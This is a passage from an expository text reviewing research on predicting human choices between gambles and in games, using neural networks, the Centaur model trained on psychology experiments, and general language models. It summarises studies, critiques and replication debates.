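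The benefit of pretraining shrank as the amount of real data grew. With 1 percent of the choices13k training set, or about 100 problems, the pretrained network had an error of 1.6, compared with 3.9 for an identical network without pretraining. With the full training set, the errors were 0.945 and 0.947. With enough data, the network could learn from human choices nearly everything it had gained from the psychological theory. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) applies the same idea to gambles described in words, by first training a model on BEAST's predictions for 20,000 numerical problems.

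### BEAST-GB and the prediction contests

Psychological theory can also be an input to the model. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a second contest, held in 2018. Teams received people's choices on 210 problems and had to predict the choices on 60 others, which the organizers kept secret until the deadline. Bourgin and colleagues won with a method now called BEAST-GB. GB stands for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The trees received the numbers that describe each problem, BEAST's prediction, and 13 features based on the mechanisms in BEAST.

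The organizers also converted each error into an equivalent number of observations, which is roughly how many people's choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model did.

| Entry | Rank among 20 | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST-GB | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best model without machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only model without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

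The top two entries did not differ significantly, and the winner's predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's. Most of the accuracy in this contest therefore came from the psychological theory, and machine learning made modest corrections. Small test sets also make close rankings unreliable. When Bourgin and colleagues repeatedly drew 210 problems from choices13k, BEAST's error varied widely between samples.

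The designers' choice of psychological theory mattered more. Plonsky and colleagues compared theories on problems where people had not yet received feedback, which should have favoured prospect theory. BEAST scored 15.2 equivalent observations, compared with 7.2 for a version of prospect theory with random errors, although BEAST's parameters came from a broader set of choices. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations and the Potential Benefit* takes the earlier contest as evidence that a field can work for decades within one theory's assumptions when others would predict better.

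The evidence on transfer is mixed. In a later abstract, Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB outperforms deep learning on large datasets and generalizes well across experimental contexts. In the 2019 paper, the researchers tested the same method on two datasets of games in which players move in turn. Adding machine learning to an existing psychological model improved its predictions on both datasets, and on one the combined model beat every entry in the original contest for those games. The method therefore worked in a new setting, but the researchers started from a different psychological model and trained on choices from the games, so these tests don't show whether a model can apply what it learned from gambles to a new kind of decision.

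### When a network learns the experiment

A more direct test is to train a network on one set of gambles and have it predict choices in another. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) did this with choices13k and the laboratory data from 2015. The problems had the same format, so a network that had learned how people choose should have done well on both. The table shows the errors on test problems from each dataset.

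| Model | Trained on | Laboratory | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pretrained on BEAST | Laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Random forest with psychological features | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Same network without pretraining | choices13k | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Peterson and colleagues' context-dependent network | choices13k | 2.01 | 1.33 |

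Every model did worse on the dataset it had not seen. The network trained on laboratory data was the best at predicting laboratory choices and the worst at predicting choices13k. Psychological features or pretraining reduced this drop in performance, so built-in theory can still help models transfer to another dataset even when there is plenty of training data.

Thomas and colleagues traced much of the difference to problems in which one gamble was clearly better. Suppose gamble A pays $96 with probability 0.9, and otherwise $14 or $12 with equal probability. Gamble B pays $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.1. For any amount, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more. In the laboratory, the share of choices for the better gamble in such problems was mostly between 84 and 100 percent. Online, it ranged from 62 to 97 percent.

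They suspected that the online workers had chosen more randomly than the laboratory participants. To test this, they adjusted the predictions of the network trained on laboratory choices by assuming that some online workers guessed and the rest chose like the laboratory participants, but less consistently. The best fit had 27.6 percent guessing and multiplied everyone else's log-odds by 0.62. If 95 percent of laboratory participants would take a gamble, this model predicts that 86 percent of the online workers who are not guessing would take it, and 76 percent of online workers overall. The adjustment reduced the network's error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53, which closed more than half of the gap between it and the networks trained on that dataset.

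Two parameters therefore explain much of what had looked like a difference in how people value gambles. Because Thomas and colleagues estimated them from choices13k, the result shows that random choice is enough to explain much of the gap, but not that a quarter of the workers actually guessed. The online and laboratory experiments also differed in other ways, including how many rounds people played.

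### How much of the detail is about people

These models reach the third grade of detail, which is named biases with measured strengths. The mixture of theories goes slightly further because it also predicts when loss aversion will be strong or weak. None of them learns how people reach a decision. BEAST describes steps a person might go through, but a network trained to reproduce its predictions learns only the resulting proportions. Averages also hide differences between people, since one person who always takes gamble A and another who always takes B produce the same average as two people who each toss a coin.

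The broad findings probably hold for people in general. Loss aversion and the overweighting of small chances were known long before choices13k, and the networks recovered both without a formula for either. Peterson and colleagues also replicated their main results with new participants and 1,000 new problems. The sizes of the effects are less certain. The learned overweighting of small chances was much weaker than in most earlier studies, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to their wider range of problems. The mixture of theories also uses a fixed number for the share of people who take a dominated gamble, and that number comes from the kind of problem on which online workers and laboratory participants clearly differed.

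As with Alice's lunches, the choices alone do not show whether loss aversion is a preference or a mistake. Dominated gambles are the easiest case to judge, since anyone who prefers more money to less should want the better one. But a worker who takes the worse gamble may have misjudged it or not read it, and the dataset records the same choice either way.

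## Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments

A network that takes only payoffs and probabilities as input cannot predict what someone will do in a memory test or a learning game. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, removed this limit by writing out 160 psychology experiments as text and training a language model, Centaur, on them. They say Centaur can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment researchers can express in words.

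### How a session becomes text

The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, and others cover areas such as memory. Binz and colleagues transcribed each experiment by hand and kept the instructions close to those the participants had read. Each document records one person's whole session in order.

Suppose a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, J and F, without knowing how many points either tends to give. After the instructions, her transcript might read: "You press J and get 54 points. You press F and get 31 points." In the real transcripts, double angle brackets mark the key that the person pressed. Centaur reads everything up to that key and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. As with a reward model, training reduces a loss, which is lower when Centaur assigns a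 higher probability to the key she pressed. Binz and colleagues computed the loss only on participants' responses, so Centaur was not trained to predict the instructions or the points.

Centaur consists of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. Training left Llama's own parameters fixed and adjusted only the added ones, in a single pass through the data that took about five days. Most of Centaur's information about language and people therefore presumably comes from Llama. Versions of Llama trained further for other purposes, such as reasoning, predicted participants' behaviour no better than the original, so Centaur's improvement came from the behavioural data.

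### Predicting new participants

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average loss per response was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for 14 cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, including a version of prospect theory and several models of learning from rewards. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 56 and 57 percent for the person's actual response. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

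The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, each cognitive model used the same parameters for everybody, although researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately. Centaur reads a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one, so it can adapt to that person. Part of its lead may therefore come from information about the individual rather than from a better account of how people decide.

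A further analysis by Binz and colleagues supports this explanation. For choices13k, the dataset of gambles, they estimated the best score any model could reach given the randomness in people's choices. Centaur exceeded this estimate because it could use connections between a person's successive choices, which the estimate ignored. When it predicted each choice separately, it only matched the specialised cognitive model and reached about half of the estimated maximum. The result was the same in an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards. In these two experiments, then, Centaur's advantage over the older theories depended on access to the person's previous choices.

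### New stories, new structures and a new domain

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average losses. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the experiments allow different numbers of responses.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
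| Changed structure (a third option) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The first test used the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its own planet 70 percent of the time and to the other planet otherwise. She then trades with one of two aliens there, whose chances of giving her treasure change slowly. Psych-101 includes this version but not one in which magic carpets replace the spaceships. Centaur predicted choices in the carpet version better than a cognitive model whose parameters came from the spaceship version. Those borrowed parameters were not the main reason for Centaur's lead. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cognitive model's loss is still 0.59 when researchers fit it to other participants in the carpet experiment.

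The second test added a third option to a game that has only two in Psych-101. The cognitive model, which used parameters from the two-option game, is a weak baseline here because its loss of 0.98 was close to the 1.10 from guessing evenly among the three options. Llama, with a loss of 0.62, is a better baseline, and Centaur clearly improved on it.

The third test used an experiment with questions based on the Law School Admission Test. Binz and colleagues had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. Llama typically assigned a probability of about 15 percent to the response a person gave, and Centaur assigned 19 percent. They had no cognitive model for comparison because nothing in the training data was similar enough to supply its parameters. Centaur also had a lower loss than Llama in six more experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although in one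 the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Response times and brain activity

People usually take longer over a choice when they are less certain about it. Binz and colleagues therefore measured how evenly Centaur's probabilities were spread over the options and used this to predict nearly four million response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87 percent of the variance with Centaur's probabilities, 75 percent with Llama's and 77 percent with the cognitive models'. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), reported 58, 40 and 38 percent for an analysis that did not take logarithms, so Centaur's first place is more certain than the size of its lead. Da Pelo and colleagues object that the measure depends entirely on Centaur's choice probabilities and adds no independent evidence about how long a decision takes. Its success shows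 that the probabilities are good, which the choice data had already shown.

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans. In one analysis, 94 people had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. A simple linear model predicted their brain activity better from Centaur's internal activity than from Llama's. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants had used to respond. Binz and colleagues suggest that this accuracy may reflect how well Centaur predicts choices.

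The second analysis used brain scans of five people who read 1,000 short sentences. Training on Psych-101 raised the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 0.007 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference was not significant in any single layer of the network. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that the training had not made the model worse at predicting brain activity in an unrelated task. The result supports that conclusion, but it is little evidence that Centaur had become more like a brain.

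### Finding a decision strategy

Centaur can also help researchers find gaps in their theories. Binz and colleagues used an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. The experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, given transcripts of the choices, produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion to break a tie.

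This rule explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a better expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert. The new formula is easy to read and scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

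Suppose the first expert likes product A, the second and third like product B, and the fourth likes both. Counting the experts who like each product favours B by 3 to 2. The other strategy, following the best expert, gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A wins by 1.125 to 0.875. The formula takes a weighted average of the two strategies, and it favours A if following the best expert makes up more than 80 percent of that average.

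The formula cannot show that people combine heuristics instead of simply adding up weighted ratings, although Binz and colleagues take the result as evidence that they do. An average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With 80 percent of the weight on the best-expert strategy, the formula is the same as giving the four experts weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. A person who used those weights directly would make the same choices as one who blended two heuristics. Centaur helped find better weights, but the steps people go through remain unknown.

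### Predicting from the order of choices

Predicting one choice at a time can make a very simple model look good. Suppose someone plays a slot machine 50 times, sees that it has stopped paying and plays another one 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right and misses only the switch, the one choice that shows the person learned something.

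Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns in the order of choices. In some tasks, they removed the task description and kept the record of earlier choices. Centaur still predicted the recorded choices better than the specialised cognitive models, although a person would have nothing to base a choice on without the task. In other tasks, they removed the earlier choices, and Centaur did worse than those models, although a person can make a sensible first choice without that record.

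People do tend to repeat choices, so it is reasonable for Centaur's predictions to reflect this. Xie and Zhu worry that a model can rely on this tendency so heavily that the task hardly affects its predictions.

### Removing or replacing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks on which it had done best. They first deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened, then deleted everything except the keys people had pressed. They expected a model that relied on the task to fall to chance in both conditions. Centaur did better than the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions, and on two of the four with only the key presses.

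In a third condition, they replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text contained. A person who received this order would press J throughout. Centaur still predicted the keys the original participants had pressed, and again outperformed the cognitive models on all four tasks.

The third result is less damaging to Centaur because the transcript still contained the participant's earlier choices, many of which presumably broke the new rule. A person guessing her next key from that transcript would also conclude that she was ignoring the instruction to press J. Centaur's training rewards this inference because it trains the model to predict participants' choices, not to follow instructions. A better test would remove the earlier choices and have Centaur generate every choice itself, starting from the instruction.

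The result from the bare string of keys is harder to dismiss. Even so, in every task, Centaur predicted better with the original text than with any altered version. It does use information about the task, although Liu and Ding think the familiar wording may account for some of the difference.

### Letting Centaur make its own choices

Researchers can run Centaur as a simulated participant by feeding its own choices back to it instead of a person's. Centaur then can't match human behaviour just by repeating a person's last choice, because it has no record of a person's choices to copy. Binz and colleagues did this in three experiments and found that Centaur's behaviour was close to people's.

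In the two-step task, a participant may find treasure after a spaceship makes a rare flight to the wrong planet. A participant who simply repeats what worked will take the same ship again, while one who thinks about the routes will take the other ship, which usually goes to that planet. Some people learn mostly in the first way, some mostly in the second and some in both, and Centaur's simulated participants showed a similar spread. In another experiment, participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur was right about people 64 percent of the time and about the agent 35 percent of the time, a gap similar to the one in the original human study.

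Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur behaved much less like a person. They gave it two slot machines, one paying 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and swapped the odds after 50 rounds. People usually change machines within several rounds of such a swap. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly toward the machine that now paid more often. In some runs it chose the first machine until the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama, which had predicted the choices less accurately, came closer to the expected switch. This comparison is weaker because the reference choices came from a standard learning model and not from people.

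They also tested the horizon task, which was part of Centaur's training. Participants are told which of two machines to choose four times, then make either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur did not, and its share of good choices did not rise over the rounds as people's did. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1 points on the same task, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored a similar amount. Both findings could be right if Centaur explores about as much as people overall but does not adjust to the number of choices left.

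The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. The participant must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. People generally do this well. Centaur more often than people kept using an old rule after it had changed, or abandoned a rule that was still correct.

### Human limits and the missing theory

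Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of a human mind. ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), a blog post, quotes a news report with two of Bowers's examples. In a short-term memory test, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. In a reaction-time test, the researchers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, far faster than any person can.

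Centaur can look back at any part of a transcript, while a person has to hold the digits in memory. Training can teach it how often people fail at lists of ordinary length, but nothing in its design makes longer lists harder for it in the way they are for people. A model with limited memory would predict failure at 256 digits without having seen examples of it.

Bowers and colleagues also argue that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely, so nobody knows whether it reproduces many of the effects that psychologists use to choose between theories. They add that Centaur would explain nothing even if it were accurate. That is fair, but it is not a reason to reject Centaur as a simulator. Namazova and colleagues note that AlphaFold usefully predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A simulator of people would likewise be useful if it behaved realistically, but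 they think Centaur does not.

### Whether other language models do as well

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that matching people's choices is too easy to count as evidence of a human-like mind. They gave five general language models retrieved information about the two-step task and estimated each model's loss from its repeated answers. The losses were between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51, although none of the five models had trained on Psych-101.

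This experiment does not support the claim well, because the retrieved information included which aliens would give treasure in the current round, which a participant cannot know before choosing. When the researchers withheld these outcomes, the losses of the two models they retested rose to 0.669 and 0.688. These losses are much worse than Centaur's and barely better than the 0.693 expected from guessing between two options.

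Da Pelo and colleagues also argue, independently of this comparison, that Centaur lacks most of what the two-step task requires of a person. According to theories of the task, a person updates her estimates after each reward, remembers her first choice until the outcome, has a limited memory, and combines the odds of each flight with the value of each planet. They credit Centaur only with remembering the first choice. Their conclusion that it lacks a human memory limit fits the digit test. Their conclusions that it doesn't update estimates or combine odds with values are less certain, because they inferred them from Centaur's design. Centaur's parameters stay fixed during a session, but its internal activity changes as it reads each new result, and that activity might track values or flight odds. Finding out would require looking inside the network, which Binz and colleagues name as future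 work.

### Replies and plans

Binz and colleagues did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's results before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Part of the criticism already appears in their original paper, which reports that Centaur is less accurate when it predicts choices separately and describes simulation as a much stronger test than prediction. Ding told Live Science that he does not deny Centaur's value but wants to distinguish performing well from performing well for the right reasons. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, thought that four tasks could not refute the broader programme but did shift the burden of proof.

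Binz and colleagues plan to extend Psych-101 to areas such as social psychology and language, and eventually to experiments that text cannot describe. They also want to include each participant's age, personality and social background, so that a model can learn how people differ. The current data come mostly from Western, educated and relatively rich populations. Binz and colleagues have also trained a smaller model, Minitaur, from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. It predicts behavior in familiar experiments about as well as Centaur but is less reliable on new ones.

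### Learned process or learned regularities

The transfer tests are weaker evidence than they seem that Centaur has learned how people decide, because habits in the order of people's choices also carry over to new tasks. Someone who returns to a spaceship after it gives a reward will probably do the same with a magic carpet, or with one of three slot machines. A model that had learned only this habit would pass the first two tests to some extent. The improvement on logical reasoning is harder to explain this way, but it was modest, and there was no cognitive model to compare Centaur with.

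Better evidence comes from cases where the habit and the decision process lead to different choices. When Centaur had to predict people's choices between gambles one at a time, its lead over the cognitive models disappeared. It also often failed to detect on its own that a machine had stopped paying. Centaur has probably learned many regularities in what people do next, often specific to one kind of task, but there is little sign that it has learned the steps that produce them.

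For Alice, the difference would matter when the canteen starts taking orders in advance and she switches to salads. A model that relied on her past choices at the counter would keep predicting doughnuts until enough salads had appeared in the transcript. After that it would predict her well again, so the mistake would hardly lower its average score over the year.

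## How general language models expect people to choose

Centaur learned from more than ten million recorded choices. A general language model usually gets no such training, but its training text includes textbook accounts of loss aversion, advice columns about broken resolutions and many stories about people making decisions. It could have learned a good deal about how people choose from this text. Researchers test how much of this knowledge it uses in its predictions by giving it problems that people have already answered and asking what those people did.

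### Gambles, with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested five models from 2024, now several generations old, on 9,831 problems from choices13k. For each problem, a model predicted which gamble a participant would take, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning step by step. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with people's actual choices and with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

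| Model | People, at once | People, after reasoning | Expected value, at once | Expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlate at 0.48 with the expected-value rule, so they tend to choose the option with the higher expected value but often don't. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it predicted that people would follow the rule almost every time. For example, if people can choose between a certain $50 and a 50 percent chance of $110, a model that reasons this way predicts that they take the gamble, because its expected value is $55. Prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters predicts that they take the certain $50.

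Reasoning still raised the correlation with people's choices, because people tend to choose the option the rule favors. But it also made the predictions too extreme. In a check on 1,000 problems, models that had reasoned gave the same answer every time they were asked the same problem, which amounts to predicting that everyone chooses alike. If 60 percent of people take a gamble, predicting that everyone takes it gets the majority choice right but overstates the proportion by 40 percentage points. This is probably why reasoning increased the squared error for three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it. GPT-4 Turbo's error rose from 0.137 to 0.160, while networks trained on this dataset reach about 0.01.

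Liu and colleagues found a different fault in GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. Of the 18 theories of choice they fitted to those answers, the mixture of theories fit best. One of its two probability-weighting curves left probabilities unchanged. The other was nearly flat, so it treated all outcomes as about equally likely, and a 1 percent chance of $500 counted about as much as a 50 percent chance of it.

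The results were similar when the models estimated the share of people who would take each gamble, when they chose as if they were participants, and when the prompt included an invented demographic profile. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its predictions became less rational and came closer to people's actual choices. GPT-4o could therefore predict less rational choices, but did not when the prompt described a person. Liu and colleagues suspect that models expect people to be too rational partly because editors remove mistakes and fallacies from the books and articles in the training text before publication.

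### Candies and electric shocks

Liu and colleagues also tested the inverse task, in which a model infers what someone wants from what she chose. They adapted an experiment published by Jern and colleagues in 2017. Participants saw 47 decisions in which another person chose between groups of candies and always took a group that included candy X, and they ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that she liked X.

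A rational observer can do this with the noisy-rational formula and Bayes' rule. Suppose every candy is worth either 1 or 3 to her, with equal probability, and β is 1. If she takes X when it is the only option, the probability that X is worth 3 stays at 50 percent. If she takes X instead of candy A, it rises to 69 percent. If she takes X instead of a bundle of A and B, it rises to 78 percent.

A second version of the experiment used electric shocks as the items, and this reverses part of the pattern. Suppose each shock is worth −1 or −3. If someone chooses shock X over shock A, the probability that X is the milder kind is again 69 percent. If they choose X over A and B together, the probability is only 57 percent, because most people would rather have one shock than two, whatever they think of X.

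People's rankings of the candy decisions correlated at 0.98 with two rational models of this kind. One ranked decisions by the expected value of X, and the other by the probability that X was her favourite. GPT-4o made the same judgements by comparing the decisions two at a time. When it reasoned first, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Without reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51.

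People therefore interpret each other's choices as rational even though they often choose irrationally themselves. The likely reason is that assuming someone tends to pick what is best for them lets an observer who doesn't know their values learn something about those values from each choice. If the observer allows for any bias at all, the choice fits almost any values, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. The assumption is also roughly right for choices between candies, where there is little to calculate and few ways to go wrong, though it works much less well for gambles.

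People who expect others to be rational will find a rational simulation convincing, so a model can seem human in a demonstration and still predict people's behaviour badly. Liu and colleagues suggest developing separate models, one that meets people's expectations of an assistant and one that reproduces their behaviour. They did not ask people to predict others' choices in the same 9,831 gambles, so their results do not show whether GPT-4o overestimates rationality more than a person would.

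### Base models and assistants

All five of those models had gone through post-training, so the test could not separate the effects of post-training from what the models had learned from text. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

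Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and the record of play up to a decision, followed by a line missing only the decision word. They took the prediction from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, so the model did not have to write an answer. If it gave "accept" 54 percent and "reject" 36 percent, with the rest spread over other words, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54/0.90, or 60 percent. A base model can complete a line even though it cannot reliably follow instructions, so the method works the same way for both kinds of model.

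They scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and what people did, and counted which model in each pair scored higher. They left out pairs in which either model gave less than 80 percent of its probability to the decision words, or in which both models predicted poorly.

| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over how to divide a sum | 75 | 4 |
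| Buying on a seller's word, over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two matrix games, over 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In games with several rounds, base models predicted people's choices better than post-trained models in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. When Shapira and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same plain text, base models still won five times as many comparisons, so the format of the prompt does not explain the result. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to play someone selfish or emotional, did not help. In bargaining, the gap was wider among larger models.

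In the first round, however, post-trained models predicted people's choices slightly better than base models in bargaining, negotiation and the buying game. From the second round on, base models were the better predictors by 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation. By then, people have a history with their opponent. Someone who has received two insulting offers may turn down the third, even if it is better than nothing, and a buyer may stop buying from a seller who has cheated him.

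Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's predictions from what people do towards what people approve of. Their explanation starts from the standard result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the base model:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer x, r(x) is the reward, and β is now the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives 60 percent to a conciliatory reply and 40 percent to a vengeful one, the conciliatory reply has a reward 1 unit higher, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the conciliatory reply by e², or about 7.4, so the probability of the vengeful reply falls to about 8 percent. If the same shift carries over when the model completes a record of somebody else's game, the model will underestimate how often people take revenge.

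That last step is a hypothesis, since the formula describes the answers that training rewards and does not directly describe predictions. The single-round games give it some support. People's choices in those games had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium. The predictions of post-trained models had an average correlation of 0.41 with it, compared with 0.28 for base models. If post-training had simply damaged the models' knowledge of people, post-trained models should have done worse in these games too.

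The count of 213 to 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparisons are not independent. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235, and models from the same family tend to succeed and fail together. But base models also won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families. The people in these games were playing against language models, in most cases without knowing it, so they could behave differently towards human opponents.

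### Why assistants win on lotteries

The lottery result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. If post-trained models overestimate how rational people are, they should predict choices between gambles less accurately than base models do, because people are well known to depart from expected value in those choices.

One difference is that Shapira and colleagues gave the models no chance to reason. GPT-4o's correlation with expected value was 0.94 when it first worked through the numbers in writing and 0.28 when it did not. A post-trained model that has to produce a decision word immediately is probably not calculating expected values.

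The two results also measure different things. A win in a paired comparison shows that the post-trained model predicted better than its own base model, but both may predict poorly. Liu and colleagues tested no base models. In their data, GPT-4o's predictions were closer to people's choices after reasoning, though they exaggerated how rational people are, because its immediate answers had captured so little of how people choose. A shift towards the rational answer can therefore improve a prediction that was mostly noise. In the longer games, base models had already learned how people respond to their opponents, and the same kind of shift removed some of that information.

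Shapira and colleagues recommend using base models to stand in for people in repeated interactions and post-trained models for isolated decisions. They compared base and post-trained versions of open-weight models only, because developers of closed models do not release the base versions.

### Framing, the status quo and mental load

Gambles and games test whether a model can predict how people weigh outcomes. People's choices also depend on how the options are presented. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested two such biases on 1,648 people and then on seven language models. In a *framing effect*, people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In *status quo bias*, they favour an option because it is the current arrangement.

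Each participant talked to a chatbot, which presented a decision during the conversation. In one problem, an accident has trapped 100 people in a tunnel. Plan A saves 25 of them for certain, and plan B has a one in four chance of saving everyone. Other participants read that 75 people will die under plan A. In another problem, an assistant professor chooses between two colleges, and some participants read that he already works at one of them.

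Before the decision, half of the participants answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The chatbot gave the others musicians' fees and ratings relative to those of earlier musicians, and they had to compare the musicians and remember the fourth musician's details. This second group reported a much higher mental load. Psychologists have found that people under load rely more on quick intuitions, which should strengthen such biases.

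Pilli and Nallur measured each bias with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions. An h of 0.2 is about the difference between 50 and 60 percent, and 0.73 is the difference between 50 and 83 percent. The maximum, from 0 to 100 percent, is 3.14. The table compares people's results with those of GPT-4.1. The model was told it was a participant in a study and received the participants' demographic details and the conversation up to the decision.

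| Problem | People, easy questions | People, hard questions | GPT-4.1, easy questions | GPT-4.1, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lost | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| Distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Environmental message about transport | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 1.98 |
| Status quo: budget | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.89 |
| Status quo: investment | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
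| Status quo: college job | 0.46 | 0.58 | 2.78 | 2.77 |

In people, load strengthened two of the three framing effects and left status quo bias about the same. GPT-4.1 showed a significant bias in all six cases where people did, and in three of the six where they did not, so it matched people in nine of the twelve cases. But it exaggerated most of the biases. An h of 2.78 for the college job corresponds to a change from 0 to 97 percent, while the human effect was closer to a change from 50 to 72 percent. Part of the exaggeration probably comes from the settings, which made the model give its single most likely answer every time, so a slight preference for one option could make it choose that option every time.

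These classic problems also appear often in textbooks and papers, so GPT-4.1 may have learned which answer goes with which wording without learning how many people give that answer. That would fall short of the third grade of detail, which requires knowing a bias's strength as well as its name.

GPT-4.1 was even worse at predicting the effect of load. With the simplest instruction, it showed the increase for the tunnel problem, but load slightly weakened the effect of the environmental message and greatly weakened the status quo bias in the budget problem. When Pilli and Nallur told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, it got the effect of load on the environmental message right but no longer showed a clear increase for the tunnel. With this instruction, it also showed a very large status quo bias (2.77) in the investment problem, where people had shown none.

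Pilli and Nallur also calculated, for each model and instruction, how well the changes in the model's predictions under load correlated with the changes in people's choices. The best result for GPT-4.1 was 0.77. With only six problems, a correlation this large, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so one or two would be expected by chance among the 21 they calculated. They found two, this one and GPT-5's −0.77. The abstract's claim that the predictions reproduced the effect of load is stronger than this evidence supports.

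GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4.1 at showing biases where people show them. It matched people in four of twelve cases with the simplest instruction, and in five when told to answer as naturally as in everyday life. A model that showed every bias every time would have matched people in six. GPT-5 reached eight only when told to be biased. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 reached ten with the simplest instruction, so a newer or larger model is not necessarily a better guide to people. GPT-5 may have reasoned its way to consistent answers, which would fit Liu and colleagues' results, but it could also have scored four by showing biases where people had none.

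The models had little information about how tired a participant was. When Pilli and Nallur replaced participants' replies with random text, GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed. Its predictions therefore depended mainly on the chatbot's questions, so they provide limited information about the person who answered.

### Where a model's own biases come from

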